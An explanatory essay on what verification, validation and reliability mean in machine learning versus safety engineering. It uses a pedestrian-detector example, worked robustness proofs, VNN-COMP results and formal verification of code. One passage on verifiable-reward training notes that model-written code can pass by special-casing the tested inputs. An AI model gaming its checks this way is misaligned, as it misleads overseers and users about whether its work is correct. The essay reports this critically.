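# Verification, Validation and Reliability: What the Words Mean in Machine Learning and in Safety Engineering

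## How machine-learning evaluation and safety assessment work

Engineers use the words verification, validation and reliability when they check a technical system and judge how far people can depend on it. Safety engineering, which covers systems such as railway signalling, flight controls and reactor shutdown, builds its standards around these words. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, uses the same words, often for different activities. This mattered little while the two fields worked on separate products, but manufacturers now put learned components into cars, aircraft and medical devices, and people from both fields work on the same documents. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that the two communities differ in methods, standards and culture and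 have minimal contact. Each of the three words refers to a step in a field's workflow, so this section describes the workflows first.

### From hazard to safety case

Safety engineers start from harm, which means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car continuing at full speed towards a stop sign. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. Nobody achieves zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting. The National Academies committee points out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

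An analysis of this kind needs a fixed setting. The intended use is part of this setting and covers the purpose, users and conditions for which a supplier provides the system. For vehicles, engineers also specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions they designed the system to work in, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light.

The work then follows eight steps set out by the National Academies committee. Engineers identify hazards, assess their likelihood and consequences, devise mitigations, and write safety requirements. They design and build the system, verify and validate it, monitor and maintain it in service, and document the whole process, with formal certification where a sector requires it. A requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. Textbooks draw the development part as a V, with requirements and design down the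 left arm, implementation at the bottom and the checks up the right arm. Roughly, verification means checking whether a part meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the result suits its purpose. The people who do the checking should be a separate team from those who specify and build the system.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, shows how to derive numerical safety requirements for a traffic-sign detector. Analysis of the whole vehicle first sets how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car meets over that distance gives the tolerable probability of missing any one of them. Each sign appears in many successive camera frames, so the detector can miss it in some frames, and the system architect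 works out how many detections the car needs. Speed and worst-case braking performance then determine how far away those detections must happen. The resulting requirement is that the learned component must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one lies within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, because stopping for a sign that isn't there risks a rear-end collision.

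The 95% thus reflects what this car needs, and would be different for a car with weaker brakes or a second sensor. Anyone who doubts the figure can trace how it was derived and dispute a step. The machine-learning team receives most of this derivation from others. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that Hawkins applies, leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle.

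In many industries, the developer has to present a safety case to somebody else. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals instead of prescribing how to meet them, and operators had to show how they met those goals. The offshore oil and railway industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. Critics point out that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that industries have adopted them largely because they look sensible. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the official review of the loss of a Royal Air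 Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

### From data to a released model

Machine learning starts from examples. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, each example is labelled with the right answer, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for an image of a road sign. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into four stages: managing the data, learning the model, verifying it and deploying it.

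Developers collect and label data, sometimes add synthetic examples where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, and split the collection into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model. An algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, of which a large network has millions or billions, to reduce a loss function, a single number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training examples. Developers use the tuning set to choose between candidate models and between settings such as the size of the network. Machine-learning practitioners usually call this the validation set, and Ashmore and colleagues warn in a footnote that the frequent checks developers run on it differ in kind from validation in software engineering. Developers keep the test set out of both steps and use it to measure the finished model.

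Practitioners split the data because a model can do well on its training images by fitting their accidental details, including noise, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting. Choosing between models causes a milder version of the same problem. If a team compares a hundred candidates on the same tuning images, the winner probably leads partly by luck, so its score on those images is too high. Data not used to fit or choose the model gives a fairer estimate.

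That estimate still applies only to inputs like those in the test set. In Hawkins's example, the developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and hold back a fifth of each class for testing, but the car is meant for British roads. Because the test images are also German, a good score on them does not by itself show how well the model will work in Britain. Hawkins addresses the mismatch by checking the data against written data requirements and removing signs that British roads do not have.

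If the score satisfies the developers, they release the model, monitor it and retrain it as new data come in. Otherwise, they collect more data or train the model further. Ashmore and colleagues observe that the verification stage is often light for non-critical products, which seems reasonable for something like a photo filter.

Safety researchers have made this workflow stricter. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) asks for another dataset, called verification data, which a different group gathers to try to break the model and which the developers never see. It uses "development data" to mean the training and tuning sets together.

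Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the scheme to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team used each figure in no more than one data set. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data, so the model had to recognise them without having been trained on either. SMIRK's operational design domain is very easy, with clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, yet the safety case for its learned component took 34 separate documents and other pieces of evidence.

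### Where the workflows fit badly

The two workflows look compatible because both end in tests on a finished product. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), based mainly at a Fraunhofer institute for software engineering in Germany, compared them in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*. They took established terms from software testing and looked for the counterpart of each in the testing of a learned component. Their running example is a model that names the type of traffic sign in an image taken on German roads.

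| Term in software testing | Conventional software component | Learned traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test object | Program code | The trained model, since tests of the training code alone do not show what the model has learned |
| Specification | A document meant to be complete and checkable | Task, conditions of use and quality targets; only examples define the behaviour |
| Requirement for correctness | The right output for each specified input | A probability, such as 91% for recognising stop signs |
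| Test case | Inputs, conditions and expected result, designed for a purpose | One image and its true sign type, usually from a representative sample |
| Coverage | Share of the test requirements that the cases address | Seldom explicit; could include rain, a dirty lens and their combinations |
| End of testing | Sufficient coverage | The end of the data set |
| Test report | Failed cases and coverage | An overall figure, such as accuracy |
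| Response to failure | Find the fault, repair it | If the overall target is missed, build a new model and gather a new test set |

Several rows have near equivalents. The conditions of use, which Jöckel and colleagues call the target application scope, serve much the same purpose as an operational design domain. A probabilistic requirement can also be precise. One of their examples is 95% accuracy, with 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is no lower. If the test images are independent draws from the intended conditions, 135 images without an error are enough to support that claim, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get them all right less than once in a thousand attempts. If the model makes one error, the team needs 181 images.

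The trouble lies in the rows on specification and failure.

A conventional component has a written specification, from which a tester can derive cases and argue that they cover what matters. For a learned component, according to the National Academies committee, a set of training examples replaces the specification. No set can contain every possible image, so the specification has gaps, and developers have to assume that the model will behave sensibly between the examples, which is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms. But learning from examples is also useful, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Hawkins and colleagues accept this but point to a problem with rare events, which include most accidents. The data contain few examples of them, yet developers must still show that the system controls the risk. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*,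 adds that the opacity of these models makes it harder to trace how one arrived at an output.

A learned component can have requirements, and the stop-sign detector has several, with numbers, but it has no rule that gives the right output for each input. This problem is not wholly new. Hawkins and colleagues see some resemblance to complex conventional software, such as avionics, but say that learning widens the gap between what people intend and what they manage to specify.

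The row on failure probably matters more in daily practice. When conventional software gives a wrong answer, an engineer looks for the fault, such as a wrong comparison in one line of code, corrects it and runs the failed case again. For a learned model, Jöckel and colleagues find "no concept equivalent to a fault". All the parameters together produce the wrong answer, and no single one of them is the mistake. Developers can add a misread image to the training data and train until the model gets it right. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this success shows little, because the new model may still fail on other images of the same kind. An image that has guided the repair also can no longer serve as an independent test. For the same reason, Jöckel and colleagues want a new test set whenever a model fails its target and the developers build another model.

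If developers notice that errors cluster in images with bright sunlight, they can collect more such images and retrain the model. However, this targets a type of scene, and developers can only find out whether it worked by measuring the model's performance again.

Accuracy figures are hard to use in hazard analysis because they count all errors equally. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 lowers accuracy as much as misreading it as 70, but only the second error makes a car drive too fast. A safety assessor wants to know which errors occur and under what conditions, while machine-learning reports usually give only the number of errors.

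### A pedestrian detector

The differences are easier to follow with an invented example. A supplier builds a pedestrian detector for a passenger car. A single camera sits behind the windscreen, and a neural network marks each pedestrian in the image with a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A conventional program estimates whether the car and the pedestrian are on a collision course. If they are, and the score exceeds a threshold, the program triggers emergency braking.

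The intended use is to back up an attentive driver in town traffic. The operational design domain covers surfaced town roads at up to 50 km/h, by daylight or under street lamps, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow or fog. The two hazards, which Borg and colleagues also identified for SMIRK, are that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian and that it brakes when no pedestrian is there. They judged the missed pedestrian more severe, even though the driver can still brake in that case but cannot counteract a false braking. The car maker's safety engineers turn each hazard into a requirement on the detector with a numerical limit. The supplier has gathered labelled images from its own test cars in several towns and split them into training, tuning and test sets. The car maker writes the safety case, and an independent assessor decides whether to accept it.

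The assessor will often see only the safety case and cannot rerun the training, so has to rely on the document's wording to learn what the supplier did. If it says that the detector "passed validation", the supplier's developers may mean that they compared candidate networks on the tuning set and kept the best. The assessor may think that somebody drove the finished car through the conditions of its operational design domain and confirmed that it protects pedestrians. Both meanings are standard in their own fields, and both can occur in one document. Hawkins's summary of the ISO specification describes developers evaluating models on a "validation dataset" and, at a later stage, engineers carrying out safety validation of the system in its vehicle. The assessor can tell which meaning applies only if the safety case describes what people did, with which data and on which version of the system.

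## What verification means in each field

Suppose the safety case for the pedestrian detector also states that the supplier "verified" the neural network. A safety assessor will look for a list of requirements and evidence that the network meets each one. A machine-learning researcher may expect a mathematical proof about the network's outputs. Someone who trains language models may think of a program that marks individual answers right or wrong.

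### Checking each requirement

ISO's *Quality management systems* (2015), the vocabulary standard known as ISO 9000, defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements. The evidence can come from a test, an inspection, an alternative calculation or a document review. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, uses nearly the same definition and applies it to each phase of development. In the software standard from the engineering association IEEE (2004), verification also means checking whether the products of each development activity conform to that activity's requirements.

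Verification in this sense is impossible without a written requirement. A result such as "94% accuracy on the test set" is a measurement, and it becomes verification only when someone compares it with a requirement for the same conditions.

In practice, much of the work is record-keeping. NIST (1996), the US standards agency, advised makers of health-care software to check that the program implements its requirements correctly and completely, and that these requirements are traceable to those of the whole system. Traceability means that a record links each requirement upwards to the reason for it and downwards to the design and the tests. Suppose the car maker requires the pedestrian detector to mark a pedestrian within 30 metres in at least 90% of camera frames when it is raining. The record links this requirement upwards to the hazard that the car fails to brake, and downwards to the rain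 images the supplier collected, a test on rain images, and the result of that test for a named version of the network.

These links let an assessor find gaps. If the rain requirement has no test, the supplier has not verified it, even if the network's overall accuracy is high. If the supplier retrains the network, the old results no longer apply, and the record shows which tests to repeat.

Engineers also start verification before the product is finished. A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, shows separate verification of the requirements, the design and the finished product. For the detector, somebody would first check that the rain requirement is unambiguous, for instance that it defines "rain". Later checks would compare the collected images with the data requirements, the trained network with its numerical targets, and the network on the car's computer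 with the one the developers tested. That last check matters because developers often compress a network to fit a small processor, which can change its outputs.

The standards also define degrees of independence for the checkers. Under IEEE's definitions, checkers are technically independent if they form their own view of the problem, managerially independent if they choose what to examine and report outside the development team, and financially independent if the developers do not control their budget. In IEC 61508, the necessary independence depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade that sets a target failure measure and the rigour of development required. An independent person may carry out the functional safety assessment for the lowest grade, but the highest requires an independent organisation. Machine-learning practitioners also care about independence, but mainly that of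 the data. Their norms allow the engineer who trained a network to test it, provided the test set is untouched, but a safety assessor would also ask who else had checked the network.

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, gave the best-known summary of this kind of verification in 1984. He defined it by the question "Am I building the product right?" and defined validation by the question "Am I building the right product?" A detector that meets every written requirement can still be the wrong product, for instance if no requirement covers people in wheelchairs.

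Boehm's formal definitions in the same article distinguish verification from validation less clearly. Verification there means checking the products of one phase against the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation means checking the finished software against the software requirements. Software built to a mistaken requirement could pass both checks. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* has the same problem. It defines the two activities jointly in terms of compliance with requirements, says that this hardly distinguishes them, and uses Boehm's two questions instead. The questions seem to have lasted because they separate faults in the product from faults in the requirements, which the formal definitions fail to do.

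### Proving a property of a network

Machine-learning researchers often use "verification" in a narrower sense, to mean proving mathematically that a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A much-studied property is local robustness, which means the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated small distance of a given input.

Take an image *a*, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class and answers with the class that has the highest score, which for this image is class *c*. Write f_j(x) for the score of class *j* on an input *x*. The network is locally robust at *a*, for the distance ε, if

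f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class *j* and every *x* with |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε at every pixel *i*.

The images that satisfy the condition on *x* form a box around *a*. All the pixels may change at once, but none by more than ε. With ε = 1/255, each pixel can become one step lighter or darker on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to prove such a property. It replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it, and works forward from the inputs to the output. A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to do by hand. Each hidden unit adds or subtracts the inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

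h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs "pedestrian" if the score *s* is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the output is "pedestrian". The method checks whether this output stays the same for every input within ε = 0.1 by computing the lowest and highest possible value at each step.

| Quantity | At the given input | Lowest | Highest |
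|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| s | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

A difference is lowest when its first term is lowest and its second term is highest, so the lower bound for *s* is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1. This is below zero, so the method has not proved that the answer stays "pedestrian".

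The network is in fact robust here. When x₁ is at least as large as x₂, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, and the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.1. When x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.2. The interval method failed to show this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately. h₁ reaches its lowest value only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ reaches its highest only when x₁ is 0.6, so no single input produces both.

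The method succeeds with a smaller box. For ε = 0.05, h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1. In general, the computed lower bound is 0.3 − 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.075, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε, which is positive for ε below 0.15. For this network and input, interval bound propagation therefore proves robustness only up to half the true limit on ε.

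Researchers call this kind of method sound because it never reports a false property as proved, and incomplete because it sometimes ends without an answer. A complete method, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. One way to achieve this is to split the box into smaller parts. If we divide the range of x₁ in the toy example into four slices of width 0.05 and repeat the calculation on each, the lower bound is 0.05 in every slice, which proves the property for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.2, splitting cannot prove the property, because the input (0.5, 0.2) gives a score of −0.1. A complete method would return this input as a counterexample.

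Tools that work this way use branch and bound, which means they compute bounds, split the undecided cases and compute the bounds again. Many split on the hidden units, since each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, and a large network has many units.

### What the tools can handle

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited entries for the seventh edition, in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and problems of the sixth, held a year earlier. Eight teams submitted tools to the sixth, and one later withdrew. The organisers scored the tools on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. A problem consists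 of a network, a property and a time limit.

Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, but the limits for all the problems in it could add up to no more than six hours. That allows six problems of an hour each, or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. The tools ran on rented cloud computers, in most cases with a single graphics processor. The organisers put a benchmark in the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and otherwise in the extended track. Some of the networks were these:

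| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input values | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | Regular |
| ViT | Image classification by small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Extended |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | Sign classification | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Extended |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Regular |
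| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Regular |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | Extended |

The largest of these networks is much smaller than current language models, which have billions of parameters or more. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The problems for the 138-million-parameter network range from changing a single pixel, which leaves the tool little to explore, to changing all 150,528 input values at once.

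The transformer benchmark shows more clearly where verification becomes difficult. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and the benchmark uses versions with only two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The allowed change was ε = 1/255, and each problem had a time limit of 100 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, despite years of work and real progress.

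The scoring rules reflect how seriously the field takes soundness. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong result lost 150. But "verified" meant different things for different tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds, which track how hidden units depend on shared inputs and so avoid much of the loss of precision in the toy example. The tool in last place, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling many inputs, and can report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes that result as high-confidence but unsound. Another tool, NNV, has an optional method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

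### Checking single answers

People who build language models often use "verification" in another sense, to mean checking a model's output. The checker may be a second model. In work on school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, one model generated a hundred solutions to each problem, another model, called the verifier, scored them, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. Such a verifier is itself a trained network and makes mistakes, such as giving a high score to a wrong solution that resembles the correct ones in its training data.

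For some tasks, an ordinary program can check a model's work by comparing a final number with a stored answer or running code against tests. Developers use these checks in a training method called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model attempts a problem many times, the program rewards the attempts that pass, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The program checks only what its author wrote it to check, so a solution can pass by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning, and code can pass by treating the tested inputs as special cases. The product usually doesn't include the checking program, so users receive answers that it hasn't checked.

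The strictest output checkers are proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because it hardly matters if the model invents nonsense, since the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a large example, in which the company's model Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

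The kernel's check establishes that this proof is correct, but not how often Claude would fail on another theorem or how it behaves on tasks other than proofs. A score from a verifier model or a passed test in training likewise applies to only one answer, whereas a safety requirement such as the one about rain covers everything the system does under stated conditions.

Checking single answers can give a guarantee about the whole system if the product releases only answers that an exact checker has accepted. No answer that fails the check then reaches a user, however unreliable the model is. This works well for proofs, because a system whose proof is rejected loses only time and can return nothing and try again. It would not work for the pedestrian detector, because no exact checker exists for whether a pedestrian is in the picture. If one did, the car maker would use it as the detector. A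 checker also can't supply the right answer when it rejects a wrong one, and a car that doesn't brake while it waits for an acceptable answer may hit someone.

### From "formally verified" to "meets its requirements"

Of the machine-learning senses of verification, a proof about the network comes closest to what a safety assessor wants, because it concerns the component itself. IEC 61508 also lists formal proof as a technique for verifying software. Suppose the supplier proves, for each of 1,000 test images with pedestrians, that the detector still marks the pedestrian if every pixel changes by up to one brightness level. The safety case then reports that the supplier "formally verified" the network. A reader could easily conclude that the detector meets at least some of its requirements.

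The requirement about rain does not follow. Raindrops on the windscreen and streaks in the air change some pixels by dozens of levels, so an image of the same street in rain lies far outside the box around the dry image. A parked van that hides a pedestrian's legs also puts the image outside the box, because it replaces whole areas of the picture. An image of a street the supplier never photographed isn't near any of the 1,000 images. Even the next frame from the same camera usually falls outside the box, because edges shift as the car moves forward. For example, when the edge between a dark coat and a bright wall shifts by a pixel, the pixels along it change from dark to bright.

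Local robustness also concerns whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. In the formula, class *c* is whatever the network answers for the original image. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a tool can prove that it makes the same mistake for every image in the box. Users of these tools normally start from images that the network classifies correctly, but they judge correctness by the label that a person gave the image, and the proof only extends that label to the neighbouring images.

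The proof nevertheless covers every allowed change to an image, which testing cannot do. An image with 3,072 input values, as in the transformer benchmark, has about 3 to the power of 3,072 neighbours if each value can stay the same or move one level up or down. That is a number with 1,466 digits. A tester can try millions of these neighbours, or use an attack that searches for the worst ones, and still miss the one that fools the network. The transformer benchmark excludes images on which such an attack succeeded, using 1,000 restarts per image. For the remaining images, only a proof could establish that the network was robust, because the attack might have missed a neighbour that fools it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes the difference in logical terms, with formal verification making claims about all cases and testing making claims about cases that exist.

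This is valuable when the requirement concerns a region that the proof covers. If the car maker requires that camera noise of one brightness level not change the detector's answer, the proof is direct evidence that the detector meets that requirement at the 1,000 images, and better evidence than any test could provide.

A proof can match a requirement even more closely when the network's inputs are physical quantities instead of pixels. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks to VNN-COMP that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties require the estimate to lie within an expected range whenever certain inputs lie within given ranges. An engineer can read such a property as a requirement, decide whether the ranges are right, and accept a proof as verification in the sense of ISO 9000. So proofs about the pedestrian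 detector fall far short of its requirement mainly because nobody knows how to describe rain, or a half-hidden person, as a set of pixel values.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by proving things about scenes instead. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains two networks. The first, a generator, produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The second estimates the distance from that image. The verification tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance when the distance and the four numbers vary within small ranges. These variations are closer to what a car meets on the road, but the proof applies to generated images. It helps with real ones only as far as the generator produces what a real camera would record, and somebody has to establish that by other means.

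VNN-COMP deals with what a network outputs for a given input. Manzanas Lopez (2022) contrasts it with a sister competition, ARCH-COMP, in which tools analyse a network together with the moving system it controls. Such an analysis can prove, for example, that a controlled car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. The requirement that the car must stop before it reaches the pedestrian also needs this kind of proof, because it involves speed, brakes and the delay between detection and braking. A proof about the detector alone can be one step in the argument that the car meets this requirement.

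### Proofs about ordinary code

Formal verification of conventional software gives stronger results, and these have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into general statements and proved them, and the kernel of Rocq checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements cover 239 of these tests. Each states that the compiled program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under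 64 megabytes.

This region contains every possible file up to that size, so it is far larger than a box around an image. The proofs can cover so much because code has rules that a proof can follow step by step, and because "does not crash" has an exact meaning for every input. OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. It also says the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them.

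The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file and run on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They rely on a mathematical model of Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (in which a program loads shared code when it starts) and misbehaving hardware among the risks left out. The proofs also do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, a decompression library could return the wrong file without crashing and still satisfy the property.

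Most users do not run the libraries in the setting that the proofs assume. Anthropic and Theorem note that people mostly use x86 or ARM processors and link the libraries dynamically to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that one routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting, but the version glibc selected on Leip's x86 machine takes 316. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved a security property for a complete x86 program with glibc. Their proof assumes one particular processor model and still excludes dynamic linking. The proved statement also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins.

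Even with strong proofs, errors can remain in the parts of a system that the proofs don't cover or that they rely on. A blog post by kirancodes describes lean-zip, a compression library with proofs for its compression and decompression steps. The bugs were outside those steps. One was in the code that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and another was in Lean's supporting software, which every proof about the library relies on. An announcement about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly, referred to the "correctness" of certain instructions. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the developers had verified only the instructions' soundness, which roughly means that nobody can pass off a false result as genuine, and the proofs assumed that other parts of the system were correct.

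The specification, the formal statement that the proof is about, can also contain errors. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI systems write programs and prove in Lean that they are correct. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of 161 entries, although its developers had accepted every one. A program proved correct against a wrong specification can still do the wrong thing. Boehm's distinction therefore applies within formal verification too. The proof establishes that the program was built right according to the specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes the right program.

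That judgement is easier if there is less to read. In the Google DeepMind project *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging service Signal. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proofs rest on. The properties, such as authentication, are close to what a user of a messaging service would ask for, so an assessor could trace them to a security requirement much more easily than a proof that a program doesn't crash.

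Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved and the parts they took on trust. The supplier of the pedestrian detector would then have to write that it had proved, for 1,000 images, that a change of one brightness level per pixel does not make the detector lose the pedestrian. From that sentence, an assessor can see that the rain requirement still needs a test.

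## What validation means in each field

The supplier's report on the pedestrian detector also gives a "validation accuracy" of 92.4%. This is the share of images in the tuning set that the network judged correctly, and the developers used it to choose the network. An aviation engineer may take "validation" to mean a review of the requirements, and a medical researcher may take it to mean a trial on data from another hospital. Each meaning is correct in its own field, but only the developers would know from the word that the figure is probably too high.

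### From employment tests to the validation set

The machine-learning usage goes back to psychology. In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists who designed tests for choosing employees called a test valid if its scores predicted how well people would do the job. They often worked out the scoring rule by looking for answers that separated good workers from bad ones in a sample, and such a rule could fit that sample much better than it fit new people. Albert Kurtz reported an extreme case in 1948, in which an expert on the Rorschach inkblot test studied the responses of 80 life insurance managers and picked out 32 features that seemed to separate the good managers from the bad ones. A score built from these features classified 79 of the 80 correctly. In a second group of 41 managers, the correlation between score and success was 0.02. Psychologists called this kind of check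 on a second sample cross-validation.

Statisticians later made cross-validation into a procedure for a single dataset. With 1,000 examples, they might form five groups of 200, fit a model on four groups and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been used once for scoring, then average the five scores. In the title of Mervyn Stone's 1974 article, *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, "choice" means picking between methods and "assessment" means estimating how well the chosen one will do. A score that has guided the choice is no longer a fair assessment, so careful users nest one round of cross-validation inside another, using the inner round to choose and the outer round to assess.

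Training a large neural network five times takes a lot of computing, so developers usually split the data once instead. Brian Ripley, a British statistician, defined the resulting sets in a 1996 textbook, and Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024) reprint his definitions in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*. Ripley called the set used for tuning, such as choosing the number of hidden units, the validation set. He reserved the test set for a fully specified classifier.

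Some machine-learning authors swap the terms "validation set" and "test set": they "test" candidate models during development and "validate" the chosen model at the end. This arguably fits ordinary English better, since to validate something is to confirm it. But a reader who sees "validation set" then has to find out when the developers used it.

### What the tuning set is for

The loss on the training images is a poor guide for choosing settings such as the number of layers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, explains why by distinguishing several sources of error. Approximation error is the gap between the true relation and the closest function that the chosen type of model can represent. Estimation error arises because the training data are only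 a sample. A larger network can reduce approximation error but leave more room for estimation error. The training loss hardly reflects estimation error, so it tends to favour the larger network even when that network does worse on new images. Developers can see the combined effect of both errors on the tuning set.

Developers also use the tuning images to decide when to stop training. The algorithm goes through the training images many times, and after each pass they measure the error on the tuning images. This error typically falls at first, then rises as the network begins to overfit, while the training loss keeps falling. They keep the version with the lowest tuning error. The error also jumps up and down from one pass to the next, so they need a rule for deciding that a rise is real, such as waiting for ten passes without improvement.

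The pedestrian detector's developers would probably use the same tuning images to set the confidence threshold for braking and to choose between different networks. Such decisions depend on the images, although the algorithm never adjusts a parameter to fit them. The supplier can therefore truthfully say that the network never trained on these images and still report an inflated score.

### How inflated a tuning score can be

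Suppose the developers try 100 configurations, all of which happen to have a true accuracy of 90%, and score each on 1,000 tuning images. The standard error of one score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

Most of the scores will lie within a point or two of 90%, but the developers keep the highest. If the errors of the configurations are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.51 standard errors above the mean:

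90% + 2.51 × 0.95 ≈ 92.4%.

The supplier's figure could therefore come from a network with a true accuracy of 90%. Choosing the configuration with the highest score did no harm, because all the configurations were equally good. But it would be a mistake to treat that score as an estimate of the network's accuracy on new images. A reader who did so would expect 76 errors in 1,000 images, when the network would make about 100.

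The size of the effect depends on how many candidates the developers compare and on how many images they use:

| Candidates | Tuning images | Expected best score if all have a true accuracy of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 91.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 92.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 93.1% |
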